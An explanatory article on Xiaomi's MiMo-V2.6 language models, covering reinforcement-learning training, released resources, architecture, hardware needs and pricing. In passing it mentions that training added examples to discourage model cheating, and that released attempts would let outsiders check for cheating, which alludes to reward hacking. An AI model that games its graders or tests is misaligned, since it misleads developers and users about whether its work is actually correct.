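# Xiaomi's open release of MiMo-V2.6: the reinforcement-learning resources and the technical report

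## What is MiMo-V2.6, and how does reinforcement learning train such a model?

MiMo-V2.6 is a family of large language models from Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars. On 21 September 2026 the company released two of them, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without paying Xiaomi (Franzen, *'Better than DeepSeek'*, 2026). Many companies release weights, but Xiaomi also published an unusually full account of one training stage, reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The fullest part of Xiaomi's account is a technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by Qiao, Hua, Ou and colleagues.

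Luo Fuli leads the MiMo team and is the corresponding author of the MiMo-V2.6 technical report. *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* (Ngo, 2025) reports that she confirmed her move from the AI company DeepSeek in November 2025. The MiMo series began in April 2025 with MiMo-7B, a small model trained by RL on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems (*MiMo*, 2025). V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, followed in December 2025, and the V2.5 series in April 2026.

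### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to calculate how probable each possible next token is. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, and Flash has 310 billion. Training adjusts the parameters so that the right tokens become probable.

Most of this happens in pre-training. The model works through web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, and later through images and sound, learning to predict what follows. Pro was trained on 30 trillion tokens and Flash on 48 trillion. Xiaomi seems not to have repeated this stage for V2.6. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), reports that the pre-trained base is unchanged from V2.5. Xiaomi's page on V2.5 is consistent with this, listing the same 310 billion parameters and 48 trillion tokens. Pre-training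 was followed by mid-training, a further round on material chosen for the work to come, such as records of AI agents doing jobs and the contents of whole code repositories.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees requests paired with good responses and learns to produce similar ones. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. For V2-Flash, the team used millions of these examples and had its own specialised models write the responses, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The team kept this stage short for V2.6.

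Up to this point the model has been imitating. Some person or some other model must already have produced the text it learns from, and it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. RL drops the model answer. The model does the job itself, in its own way, and learns from the result. The price is a much thinner signal. An example corrects the model at every token, whereas a score may arrive once, at the end of an attempt that ran to a hundred thousand tokens. Much of what Xiaomi did in V2.6 is an effort to get more out of that score. (RL was not quite the end: in a last round the models learned from specialised teacher models, partly to cover skills that are hard to score.)

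### One repair task from start to finish

Most of the RL trains the model to work as an agent, which means acting in steps through software tools and checking the result of each step before choosing the next. For example, one task quoted in *MiMo-V2.6* is to fix a misleading error message in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The message appeared when a user removed a required column from a TimeSeries, a kind of table in the library.

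The environment is the computer setting in which the model works. For a repair task, it is a container that holds the project's code as it stood before the historical fix, along with the other software the code needs. Xiaomi cuts off the container's network access and deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the published fix in either place. Every attempt starts from the same state.

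The harness is the software around the model that passes it the instructions and the bug report, carries out its commands, and manages how much of the growing record stays in its input. A harness can be very simple. The one for V2-Flash offered three tools: one to run a command, one to replace text in a file, and one to declare the job finished. It didn't prescribe an order of work, so that the model would learn good working methods by itself during training.

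In one possible attempt, the model reasons briefly about where the message could come from and issues a command to search the code for it. The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model opens the file, writes and runs a few lines of Python that remove a compulsory column, and sees the misleading message. It edits the check that produces the message, runs its few lines again, runs the project's existing tests, and calls the finishing tool. The complete record of reasoning, commands and results is one trajectory, which many sources call a "rollout". *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same team, reports that trajectories in coding tasks often exceed 100 turns. In the V2.6 runs, the average trajectory was roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

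The grader scores the trajectory. In a repair task, it starts from a set of tests, which are short programs that call the repaired code and check the results. Some tests failed before the historical fix and should pass after a correct repair. Others passed both before and after the fix and should still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. Where a historical fix existed, Xiaomi checked that the tests behaved this way in eight repeated runs, since a test that sometimes fails by accident could cause a correct repair to be marked as a failure. The reward is 1 for an attempt that passes and 0 for one that fails. Other kinds of task are graded by a rule, a checklist that a language model applies, or a second AI agent that inspects the work.

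### From scores to learning

A score of 1 or 0 is hard to learn from by itself. A pass carries almost no information when the model nearly always solves the task, but much more when it usually fails. The 2024 DeepSeekMath paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which addresses this by having the model attempt each task several times and comparing the scores. The "policy" is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action.

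The comparison yields a number for each attempt, the advantage, which sets how strongly training will reinforce or discourage it. In the simplest form, where the reward of attempt *i* is $R_i$ and the group has *n* attempts,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n}{n} .$$

The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward. The original method also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dong and colleagues omit that step, and the V2.6 report starts from the same difference, then makes further adjustments.

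Suppose the model attempts the Astropy repair 16 times, the group size in V2.6, and 5 attempts pass. The mean reward is 5/16, or 0.3125. Each pass gets 1 − 0.3125 = +0.6875, and each failure gets 0 − 0.3125 = −0.3125. The update makes the tokens the model wrote in passing attempts somewhat more probable and those it wrote in failing attempts somewhat less probable. The update excludes tool output, because the model did not write it.

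The same formula gives quite different weights when the task is harder or easier for the model:

| Passes out of 16 | Group mean | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | +0.9375 | −0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | +0.6875 | −0.3125 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | +0.0625 | −0.9375 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task and strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one. In the top and bottom rows every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail or all pass. Xiaomi filters out such groups before the update, but only after the model has generated them, which can waste a lot of computation. The MiniCPM RL Team, an outside group training a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics with eight attempts per problem, had to discard 55 to 70 per cent of its groups. The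 rate may well be different for a much larger model on coding tasks, but the waste arises in the same way.

Larger groups are less likely to fail completely. If a model solves a task one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, eight attempts will all fail about 66 per cent of the time, and sixteen about 44 per cent. Doubling the group also doubles the cost, and 新智元 describes 16 as a compromise between cost and the quality of the signal. RL comes late in training because a model that fails everything has no successes to learn from. Pro already scored 58.4 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, before its first RL step.

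The middle row shows a more awkward weakness. All five passing attempts get +0.6875, however good or bad they are. One may have corrected the faulty check in two lines, while another may have added unrequested special cases that the next programmer will have to clear away. This form of GRPO reinforces both equally, so Dong and colleagues built a way to rank the passing attempts.

The credit is just as coarse within an attempt. Every token the model wrote gets the same advantage, so a mistake in an attempt that passes is reinforced, and a good diagnosis in one that fails is discouraged. Some of this should average out over many attempts, since useful steps ought to appear more often in passes than in failures, but it may not average out well. In the MiniCPM RL Team's baseline run, accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from about 61 to 74 per cent in the first 150 steps, then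 did not improve over the next 250. The team blames both poor data and this coarse assignment of credit. It cleaned the data, added a second learned component that estimates token by token how well an attempt is going, and reached 81 per cent.

### How far can it scale?

It is therefore uncertain whether more RL keeps producing better models, and Luo's team made this its main question. In a post of 17 September 2026, with the V2.6 runs still in progress, she wrote that the team had spent nearly half a year since the release of V2.5 studying how far RL can scale, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *小米直播训练MiMo-V2.6模型，罗福莉称沉寂半年钻研一件事* (2026). Her essay "The Hard Road to Scaling Up RL", published around the release, describes a team of several dozen people staking all its computing power on that question. According to 新智元, she also called V2.6 very probably the largest single RL run in the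 open-source world. Outsiders can hardly check her estimate against the runs of developers who don't disclose their size.

The team describes the work as part of a larger goal, "recursive self-improvement", by which it means models that extend their own abilities through continued exploration and feedback. V2.6 does this only to a limited extent. The model generates the attempts it learns from, and an earlier checkpoint of Pro does some of the grading. People still designed the system that supplies the tasks and tests, and decided what counts as success.

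Xiaomi expanded the training in three directions:

1. More attempts. Each training step, meaning one round of attempts, scoring and updating, takes in 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each. That makes 25,088 trajectories and between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. (Luo's post put it at about 2 billion.) The system works asynchronously: it does not hold up an update until the slowest attempts have finished, but pauses them and resumes them afterwards.
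2. More varied tasks and harnesses. One run mixes programming with office work, visual design and computer security, and the model meets these tasks through a range of harnesses, so that its skills do not depend on one particular set of tools.
3. More computing spent on grading. For many coding tasks a second AI agent examines all the attempts at a task side by side. It can read the code and run further tests, and its verdict separates attempts that a bare pass or fail would treat alike.

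Each direction addresses a problem in the method itself. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the scores, a wider range of tasks guards against skills that work in only one setting, and closer grading reduces the problem of equal credit for unequal work. All three draw on the same budget, and a chip that is grading one attempt can't generate another at the same time. Xiaomi spent 12.7 per cent of the cost of Pro's RL run on the grader. Because the full runs expanded in all three directions at once, their rising scores don't show how much each direction contributed. Evidence for that has to come from smaller comparisons in which the team changed one thing at a time.

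## What did Xiaomi publish, when, and on what terms?

On 17 September 2026, around midday in Beijing, Luo posted a link to a public web dashboard that tracked the RL runs of Pro and Flash while both were still in progress. Xiaomi released the weights and the technical report four days later. It took longer to release the tasks and training code that another laboratory would need for a similar experiment, and it has kept private several things the runs depended on.

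### From the dashboard to the environments

Luo promised in the post that the team would open-source the details of its work step by step over the following weeks, IT之家 reported. Nothing was available to download at that point. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026), published on 18 September, notes that Xiaomi had announced no final specifications or prices and described the series on the dashboard only as "coming soon".

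Accounts of the release date differ by a day, partly because of time zones. Franzen's article appeared at 6:30 p.m. Pacific time on 21 September, when it was already the morning of 22 September in Beijing. Dotson (2026), in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, wrote on 22 September that the announcement was made "today". But 新智元, writing from Beijing, also gives 21 September, so the release probably fell on that date in China too.

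Xiaomi released the technical report with the weights, as a PDF in Pro's repository (its folder of files) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Dong and colleagues' companion paper on grading appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September, and the V2.6 report followed there in October. The main figures that Franzen took from the PDF on release night, including the batch size and the breakdown of Pro's costs, are the same in the October version.

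It is harder to tell which RL resources were available at release and which had only been announced. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) lists "research resources for reinforcement learning" among the things Xiaomi released, and Franzen also mentions environments and training infrastructure. But on 21 September, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face held three models and no datasets. Owners choose what to list in a collection, so the missing files could have been elsewhere. Still, the environments reportedly arrived on 8 October, which fits Luo's promise better than the headlines. The available evidence suggests that Xiaomi released three sets of weights and the report on the first day, with the tasks and RL code still to come.

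### A training run in public

AI companies that publish training curves usually do so after the run, when they can choose which curves to show. The MiMo dashboard drew its numbers directly from the trainer logs, according to TechNode. It displayed reward curves, the number of attempts, the time per step, the running cost of computing, and scores on coding tests the team ran during training. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) reported that on the first day, Pro had reached step 12 of 30 and Flash step 17 of 30.

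Publishing live carried a risk for Xiaomi. If Pro's reward had collapsed at step 20, viewers would have seen it, and the company could not have quietly started again. The team had already seen 12 steps of one run and 17 of the other before Luo shared the link, which lowered the risk. Viewers saw only totals and averages, not the attempts themselves, so nobody outside Xiaomi could check that the numbers were right or that a rising reward came from better work.

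Press records of the dashboard also let outsiders compare it with Xiaomi's later account. The 301,000 attempts it showed for Pro after 12 steps match the batch size in the technical report. But Pro's 25.1 billion tokens come to about 2.1 billion a step, which is close to the figure in Luo's post but below the report's range. Attempts may have grown longer later in the run, or the dashboard and the report may count different tokens.

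Xiaomi kept the log online after the runs ended, and the technical report links to it. The report also includes a timeline of what went wrong, from faulty GPU memory to a grader that lost its network connection. Companies rarely publish such problems, although they are what a team planning its own run would most want to know about.

新智元 reports that Luo's post drew about three million views. It paraphrases Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes widely on open models and RL, as calling the dashboard one of the coolest public resources on large-scale RL so far. Another commenter asked people to imagine OpenAI and Anthropic doing the same. Both were reacting to Xiaomi's openness before the environments were reportedly available, so their comments aren't evidence of how useful the wider set of resources proved to be.

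### What there is to download

| Item | Where | Date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, weights | Hugging Face | 21 September | MIT |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL, weights | Hugging Face | 21 September | Unconfirmed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, weights | Hugging Face | 21 September | Unconfirmed |
| Technical report | Pro's repository, later arXiv | 21 September, October | Free to read |
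| Companion paper on grading | arXiv | September | Free to read |
| Training log | Xiaomi's MiMo website | Live from 17 September | Free to read |
| About 7,000 RL tasks with verifiers, and about 1,000 music tasks | Outside the release-day collection | Reportedly 8 October | Unconfirmed |
| RL framework and small harnesses | Outside the release-day collection | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The third model in the table is much smaller than the other two. Xiaomi made it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on material generated by MiMo. It is small enough for a university group to train further, and the team intends it as a common starting point for RL experiments. The 7,000 tasks accompany it. The team counts roughly 3,000 in software engineering, 2,000 in web development, 1,000 in reproducing security flaws and 1,000 in office-type knowledge work. Each set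 has its own kind of verifier, or grader.

Franzen gives Pro's licence as MIT, as does the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on its page *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the files, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It offers no warranty.

The terms for the other items are less certain. Flash probably carries the same licence, since Xiaomi released the whole V2.5 series under MIT and expressly allowed commercial use and further training. The 9B model is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, so Alibaba's terms matter as well as Xiaomi's. The tasks could be the most complicated case, because many of the programming tasks in Xiaomi's own runs came from public GitHub projects. If the released ones did too, the code inside them keeps whatever licence its original developers chose. The technical report's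 chapter on the open resources lists no licence for any of them. Anyone who plans to redistribute the tasks, or a model built on the 9B one, should check the licence files before doing so.

Two details of the Hugging Face listing can mislead. First, it gives Pro's size as 524 billion parameters and Flash's as 159 billion, about half the true figures. This is probably because Xiaomi stores most of the weights in a four-bit format, which packs two numbers into each byte, and the site counts the bytes. Second, the suffix "-RL" doesn't by itself show whether the files hold the model as it stood after step 30 or after the later round of learning from teacher models. The difference matters for studying the effect of RL alone. Pro was at step 12 on 17 September and its weights were public on the 21st, so the schedule was tight.

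The collection contains no weights for Pro-UltraSpeed, which 新智元 counts as a third open model in the series. The press accounts describe Pro-UltraSpeed as a faster, more expensive way to use Pro through Xiaomi's service. Dotson reports that Pro and Flash are also available as hosted services from Xiaomi and through the reseller OpenRouter.

### What Xiaomi kept back

People can use and modify a model whose weights are open. Open training would also let them examine how the model was made and, in principle, reproduce it, but this requires the data, the code, the exact settings and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages). Most companies that release weights provide little of this. Xiaomi provides a good deal of it for the RL stage but very little for the earlier stages.

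The clearest omission is the pre-training data. Xiaomi names only the broad kinds of material and gives token totals for each stage. Pro was trained on 27 trillion tokens of text, then 3 trillion that also included images and sound. Xiaomi did not release the dataset, list its sources, or say how much of the text came from web pages, books and code. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the data included benchmark answers or whose copyrighted work it contained.

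The missing checkpoints matter more for RL research. On release day the collection held no base model and no copy of Pro or Flash from just before RL. Xiaomi had earlier published the base models of V2.5, and in 2025 it released the base, fine-tuned and RL versions of MiMo-7B (the last on Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-RL* page). Researchers could compare the MiMo-7B versions to measure what each training stage had changed. For V2.6 they have to rely on Xiaomi's own before-and-after scores.

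The gap may be smaller if 新智元 is right that V2.6 uses the same pre-trained base as V2.5, because that base is already public under the MIT licence. But the model also went through mid-training and supervised fine-tuning before the first RL step. In mid-training the team changed the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the parameters) and added examples meant to discourage cheating. Even the fine-tuned weights in the released format would not be enough to recreate the exact starting point, because the RL run also started with high-precision copies of the weights and part of the optimizer's internal state.

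The public checkpoint of the 9B model is the one from before RL. The team describes the model's 77.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data by domain, with programming the largest share at 23.2 billion. The release-day collection did not include the versions that the team then trained further with RL. For Pro and Flash, only the post-RL checkpoints are public, so researchers have no before-and-after pair for any of the three models.

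The collection also omits the models that helped train V2.6: the teachers from the final round, the fine-tuned MiMo model that graded general office tasks, and the grading agent for code. The technical report lists the five qualities on which that agent compared successful repairs, including whether a change was as small as the job allowed, but it doesn't include the agent's instructions. Because a grader's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions and the model behind it, another team could use the same five criteria and still reward different work.

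The released tasks are probably a small part of what the models trained on. Each run had 30 steps of 1,568 tasks, or 47,040 in total, counting repeats. The team doesn't disclose how often tasks were repeated, so the number of different tasks could be much lower, but the 7,000 released would still be a modest share unless repeats were common. Xiaomi may not be free to release some of the others, because its programming tasks came partly from its own employees' requests and material licensed from commercial data vendors. The collection also omits the roughly 750,000 attempts from each run, which would let outsiders check for cheating themselves.

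The report also omits some settings. The team states the learning rate and many other values, which makes the report more useful than most, but gives no values for the six adjustable quantities in the formula that penalises overlong solutions. During the runs, the team also changed the limits on how strongly old attempts could influence an update, based on how varied the model's output had become. The report gives the starting limits and the rule for changing them, but doesn't list the changes.

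An independent rating of an earlier model, V2-Flash, gives some idea of how V2.6 would rate. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses separate aspects of a model's openness, found public weights for both the base and finished versions of V2-Flash, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. It found no training code and no datasheet (a structured description of the training data). V2.6 should do better on code, provided the RL framework is as complete as the team describes. It would do worse on base weights unless the assessors accepted those of V2.5 instead. The few paragraphs on pre-training data in the V2.6 report are unlikely to count as a datasheet.

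## How are the models built, and what does it take to run them?

Pro and Flash are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers (6,144 of them in Pro) and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Xiaomi changed both parts to need fewer computing resources than in the standard design, and these changes largely determine how much memory the models need and how fast they run.

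### Eight experts out of 384

An ordinary feed-forward network uses all its parameters on every token. MiMo uses a mixture of experts instead. Each layer of Pro after the first holds 384 small networks, the experts, and a component known as the router picks eight of them for each token. The layer then combines the eight outputs, giving more weight to the experts that the router scored higher. Flash picks eight from 256. (The team froze the router during RL to keep the work evenly spread.)

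Pro therefore uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters, or about 4 per cent, for each token. Flash uses 15 billion of about 310 billion, or 5 per cent.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the model card for a predecessor with the same text backbone, gives dimensions that show where Pro's parameters are. If each expert consists of the usual three matrices, it has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 parameters, or about 38 million. With 384 experts in each of 69 layers, the experts total 1.0 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses eight experts per layer, which together have about 21 billion parameters. Most of the other 21 billion parameters that a token uses belong to attention and are the same for every token.

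Using only eight experts per token saves arithmetic but not memory. The next token may need a different eight, so a server has to keep all 384 experts in every layer in memory.

### Attention over a million tokens

In the attention part, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a short list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the results as weights for averaging their values. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them in a cache called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and so does the work of comparing a new query with the stored keys.

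In Pro, 60 of the 70 layers are local and process only the latest 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. The other 10 are global and process all the text so far. A fact from far back enters through one of the global layers, and the local layers then use it.

Suppose Pro is about to add a token to a text of one million. With 70 global layers it would make 70 million comparisons. Its actual design needs 10 × 1,000,000 + 60 × 128, or about 10 million:

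$$\frac{70 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 60 \times 128} \approx 7 .$$

The cache shrinks by the same factor. In each global layer, Pro stores 2,560 numbers per token: eight keys of 192 numbers and eight values of 128. Over 10 layers and a million tokens, at two bytes per number, that comes to 51 gigabytes. With 70 global layers it would be 358 gigabytes for a single conversation, more than two of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold at 141 gigabytes each. Flash has 9 global layers out of 48, so it saves a factor of 5.3. (The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* rounds this up to "nearly" six.)

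But the factor of seven is fixed, and the work in the global layers still grows with the length of the text. By the same kind of arithmetic, searching the cache in Pro takes about as much computation as everything else combined at 100,000 tokens, and about ten times as much as everything else at a million. A full context fits on one server, but processing it takes a lot of computation.

A window of 128 tokens is very short, and earlier research had found that such windows hurt performance. Part of the trouble is that standard attention weights must add up to 1, so a layer has to draw on something even when none of the nearby tokens matters. Xiaomi borrowed a remedy from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, a learned "attention sink". Where $a_{ij}$ is the result of comparing token *i* with token *j*, the weight becomes

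$$s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{a_{ik}}} .$$

The sink *b* is a number that the model learns during training. If every comparison is weak relative to *b*, all the weights fall towards zero and the layer contributes almost nothing.

The team tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model before building V2-Flash. With a 128-token window and no sink, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.3 to 54.9. With the sink it was 58.3. A 512-token window did about as well on short tests but much worse on MRCR, which asks about details of long conversations. It scored 19.6 there, against 34.4 for the 128-token window and 32.5 for the fully global model. The team guesses that a short window forces the local layers to leave all distant connections to the global ones. The one- or two-point differences could be noise, but the drop to 19.6 is less likely to be.

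Those test models handled only 32,768 tokens. Xiaomi's results for V2.5-Pro give some evidence on longer texts. The model could accept a million tokens, but it used them much less reliably than 512,000 on GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark that fills the prompt with a network of links and asks the model to trace them. Xiaomi reports that the score for finding the points that lead directly to a given one fell from 0.92 at 512,000 tokens to 0.62 at a million. On a harder search through the same networks, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.37.

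### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally runs through all its layers for each token it produces. On each pass, the chip has to fetch billions of parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several tokens in one pass therefore takes little more time than producing one. Multi-token prediction adds a small drafter that guesses the next few tokens, so the model can check them together.

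The drafter in V2.6 has five layers. It uses the latest confirmed token and some of the main model's internal state to propose the next seven tokens at once. The main model then processes all seven in a single pass, computing its own prediction at each position. It keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. If it accepts three, the pass yields four tokens instead of one. With the standard acceptance rule, the drafter affects speed but not the quality of the text, because the main model accepts or generates every token in the output.

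V2-Flash and the V2.5 models had a simpler drafter with three small modules, each predicting one token further ahead. At best, this let V2-Flash produce 3.6 tokens per pass and run 2.6 times as fast. The speedup is less than 3.6 times because drafting and checking take time.

Faster generation also makes RL cheaper, since generating attempts accounted for 43.8 per cent of the cost of Pro's run. But RL keeps changing how the main model writes, so a drafter trained beforehand gradually gets worse at predicting its output. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the team trained the new drafter on the pre-RL model, then on records from early in the run. With the new drafter, the main model accepted an average of 31.3 per cent more tokens per pass than with the old one. The team also found that slightly shorter drafts increased overall output by about 6 per cent, because the main model spent less computation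 on tokens it would reject.

### From V2.5 to the start of RL

Pro's text backbone has the same dimensions as V2.5-Pro's, including the number of experts and the window length. The million-token limit isn't new either. This supports 新智元's report that the pre-trained base is unchanged, but the match is closer for Flash than for Pro.

V2.5, Flash's counterpart in the earlier series, already took images, video and audio, and had as much pre-training as Flash. V2.5-Pro was a text model, trained on as many tokens as the text-only stage of V2.6-Pro. V2.6-Pro's stage with images, video and audio is new. The simplest explanation is that Xiaomi attached encoders for these inputs to the existing text model and continued pre-training. If so, more than post-training changed in Pro. The public base weights of V2.5-Pro lack this stage, so they are a poorer substitute for the unreleased V2.6 base than they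 first appear.

An encoder converts an image or sound into lists of numbers that the backbone can process as if they were tokens. Xiaomi trained the vision encoder separately on more than 4 trillion image tokens. Each of its lists covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a full-HD screenshot takes about 2,000 tokens of context. The audio encoder produces 6.25 lists per second, or 22,500 for an hour of speech. Together the encoders have about 1.1 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in Pro. Xiaomi trained Flash on 22 trillion tokens of mixed material and Pro on 3 trillion. Both models reply only in text.

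Xiaomi used mid-training partly to prepare both models for the very large batches it planned for RL. In early trials, the team found that AdamW, the optimizer used in pre-training, gained less and less from larger batches. Other researchers had found that Muon, a newer optimizer, works better with large batches. While AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, Muon updates each matrix of parameters as a whole, evening out the update so that no single direction dominates. Xiaomi switched to a variant called Muown, which also controls the size of each row of the matrix.

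Changing optimizers halfway through training is risky, and earlier work had reported damage from this same switch. Xiaomi saw no sudden jump in training error, which rules out a breakdown but not a small loss of quality.

Xiaomi also prepared the models to run with four-bit weights. The format, MXFP4, allows only 16 values for each weight, with a shared scale for every small block of weights. Xiaomi rounded the weights to this format during mid-training, so the models learned to work despite the rounding. Both this format and the new type of drafter became standard in V2.6. Xiaomi had already used them in a faster version of V2.5-Pro, which came out in June 2026 and is described in the model card *MiMo V2.5 Pro FP4 DFlash*.

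### Running the weights

The main requirement for running Pro is memory. At one byte per parameter, as in V2.5-Pro, the weights take up about 1,020 gigabytes. *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommends a server with eight H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total. The remaining memory can hold about two conversations of a million tokens each, and somewhat less in practice because the software also needs memory. An example from Xiaomi spreads the model over 16 chips.

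V2.6-Pro should be easier to fit in memory. With four-bit experts, its weights take up roughly 575 gigabytes, which would leave about half the memory on the same eight chips free for users' conversations. Flash's weights take up about 175 gigabytes and could fit on two H200s. These are estimates based on the size of the weights, not recommendations from Xiaomi, and a busy service would need more hardware. Pro needs a data-centre server, and Flash is far too large for an ordinary desktop computer.

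Most users will pay someone else to run the models. On 4 December 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed eight companies offering Flash. The page also gives the licence of the Flash weights as MIT, which release-day accounts had left unclear. It has a separate entry for MiMo-V2.6-Flash-MOPD, named after the team's method for learning from teacher models. The name suggests that the "-RL" weights predate that last round of training, which would make them more useful for studying RL.

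### Prices and speeds

| Service | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro from Xiaomi | $0.435 | about $0.004 | $0.87 |
| Flash from Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.003 | $0.28 |
| Flash from Featherless, the cheapest host | $0.063 | $0.013 | $0.20 |
| Pro-UltraSpeed | $4.35 | – | $8.70 |

Prices are per million tokens. The Flash and UltraSpeed prices date from 4 December. Xiaomi's price for Pro comes from Artificial Analysis in September, and IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026) gave matching prices of 3 yuan for input and 6 yuan for output on 20 October. By December at least one other host offered Pro for about a tenth less.

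For agents, the price of cached input can matter more than the standard price. An agent sends its whole record back to the model at every turn, and the server has already processed nearly all of that text. If the server still has the keys and values, it can skip that work, and Xiaomi takes 99 per cent off the price of those tokens for Pro. The listed price for Flash implies a discount of about 98 per cent. In a job of 100 turns that each add 1,000 tokens to the record, the agent sends about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. On Pro, the input would cost $2.20 at full price and about 7 cents with the discount, assuming the server finds the earlier text in its cache every time.

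A host that charges less for new tokens can still cost more overall. For the same job on Flash, the input would cost about 3 cents from Xiaomi and 7 cents from Featherless, which charges less than half as much as Xiaomi for new tokens but over four times as much for cached ones.

Measured speeds vary widely. Franzen reported on release night that Artificial Analysis had measured Pro at about 134 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis' own page gives 51, which is below average for large open models. The two measurements probably date from different times, since a hosted model slows down when many people use it. The host's equipment and settings matter at least as much. In tests through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, ModelIndex.ai found that Flash ran at a median of 29 tokens per second on Xiaomi's service, 164 on Cohere's and 563 on Featherless's. Flash needs less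 computation per token than Pro, so Xiaomi's low figure is due more to its service than to the model.

### UltraSpeed and the retirement of V2.5

Sources describe UltraSpeed as either 10 or 20 times faster than normal because there have been two versions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced the first in June, offering roughly 10 times the speed at 3 times the price. It generated more than 1,000 tokens per second, and approved applicants could join a two-week trial. Xiaomi built it with TileRT, whose software reduces delays between operations on the chip, and it ran on one standard server with eight GPUs, according to Gizchina's *xiaomi mimo v25 pro just hit 1000 tokens per second* (2026).

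Xiaomi says V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed is "up to" 20 times as fast as ordinary Pro, and it costs 10 times as much. Despite the higher multiple, it may not be faster than the service in June, because 20 times the 51 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured is again about 1,000. IT之家's *小米 MiMo：Token Plan 的 Pro / Max 套餐限时支持 UltraSpeed 超高速推理模型* (2026) reported that Xiaomi included UltraSpeed in its two larger subscription plans for a limited time from 19 November, suggesting it for uses such as automated trading and live coding help.

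Xiaomi cut its V2.5 prices by up to 99 per cent on 27 May, according to 新京报's *小米大模型上线新模式 推理速度突破1000 tokens/s* (2026), and kept the reduced prices as the ordinary prices for V2.6. It withdrew the V2.5 models from its service at 10 a.m. Beijing time on 21 October. TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) reports that Xiaomi had been redirecting V2.5-Pro requests to V2.6-Pro, and V2.5 requests to V2.6-Flash, since 14 October. A researcher testing V2.5 through Xiaomi's service that week would have received answers from V2.6 under the old name. Comparing the two generations now requires running the downloaded V2.5 weights or finding another company that still hosts them.

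## What tasks were the models trained on, and why all in one run?

Programming made up 68 per cent of the tasks in the RL runs of Pro and Flash, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. Another 13 per cent were visual design, 12 per cent general office-type work and 4 per cent computer security. The remaining 3 per cent were "context following", which 新智元 translates as instruction following. Xiaomi explains how it made the tasks for the four larger domains but not for this one.

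Xiaomi calls these figures shares of its RL tasks, which could mean the whole stock of tasks or the tasks in each batch. The batch is more likely, because the training software filled every batch to a set mixture. A step of 1,568 tasks would then contain the numbers in this table:

| Domain | Share | Tasks per step | Typical task | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 68% | about 1,066 | Fix a bug or add a feature in an existing project | Tests |
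| Visual design | 13% | about 204 | Build a website, or copy one from a picture | Comparison of attempts, or similarity to the picture |
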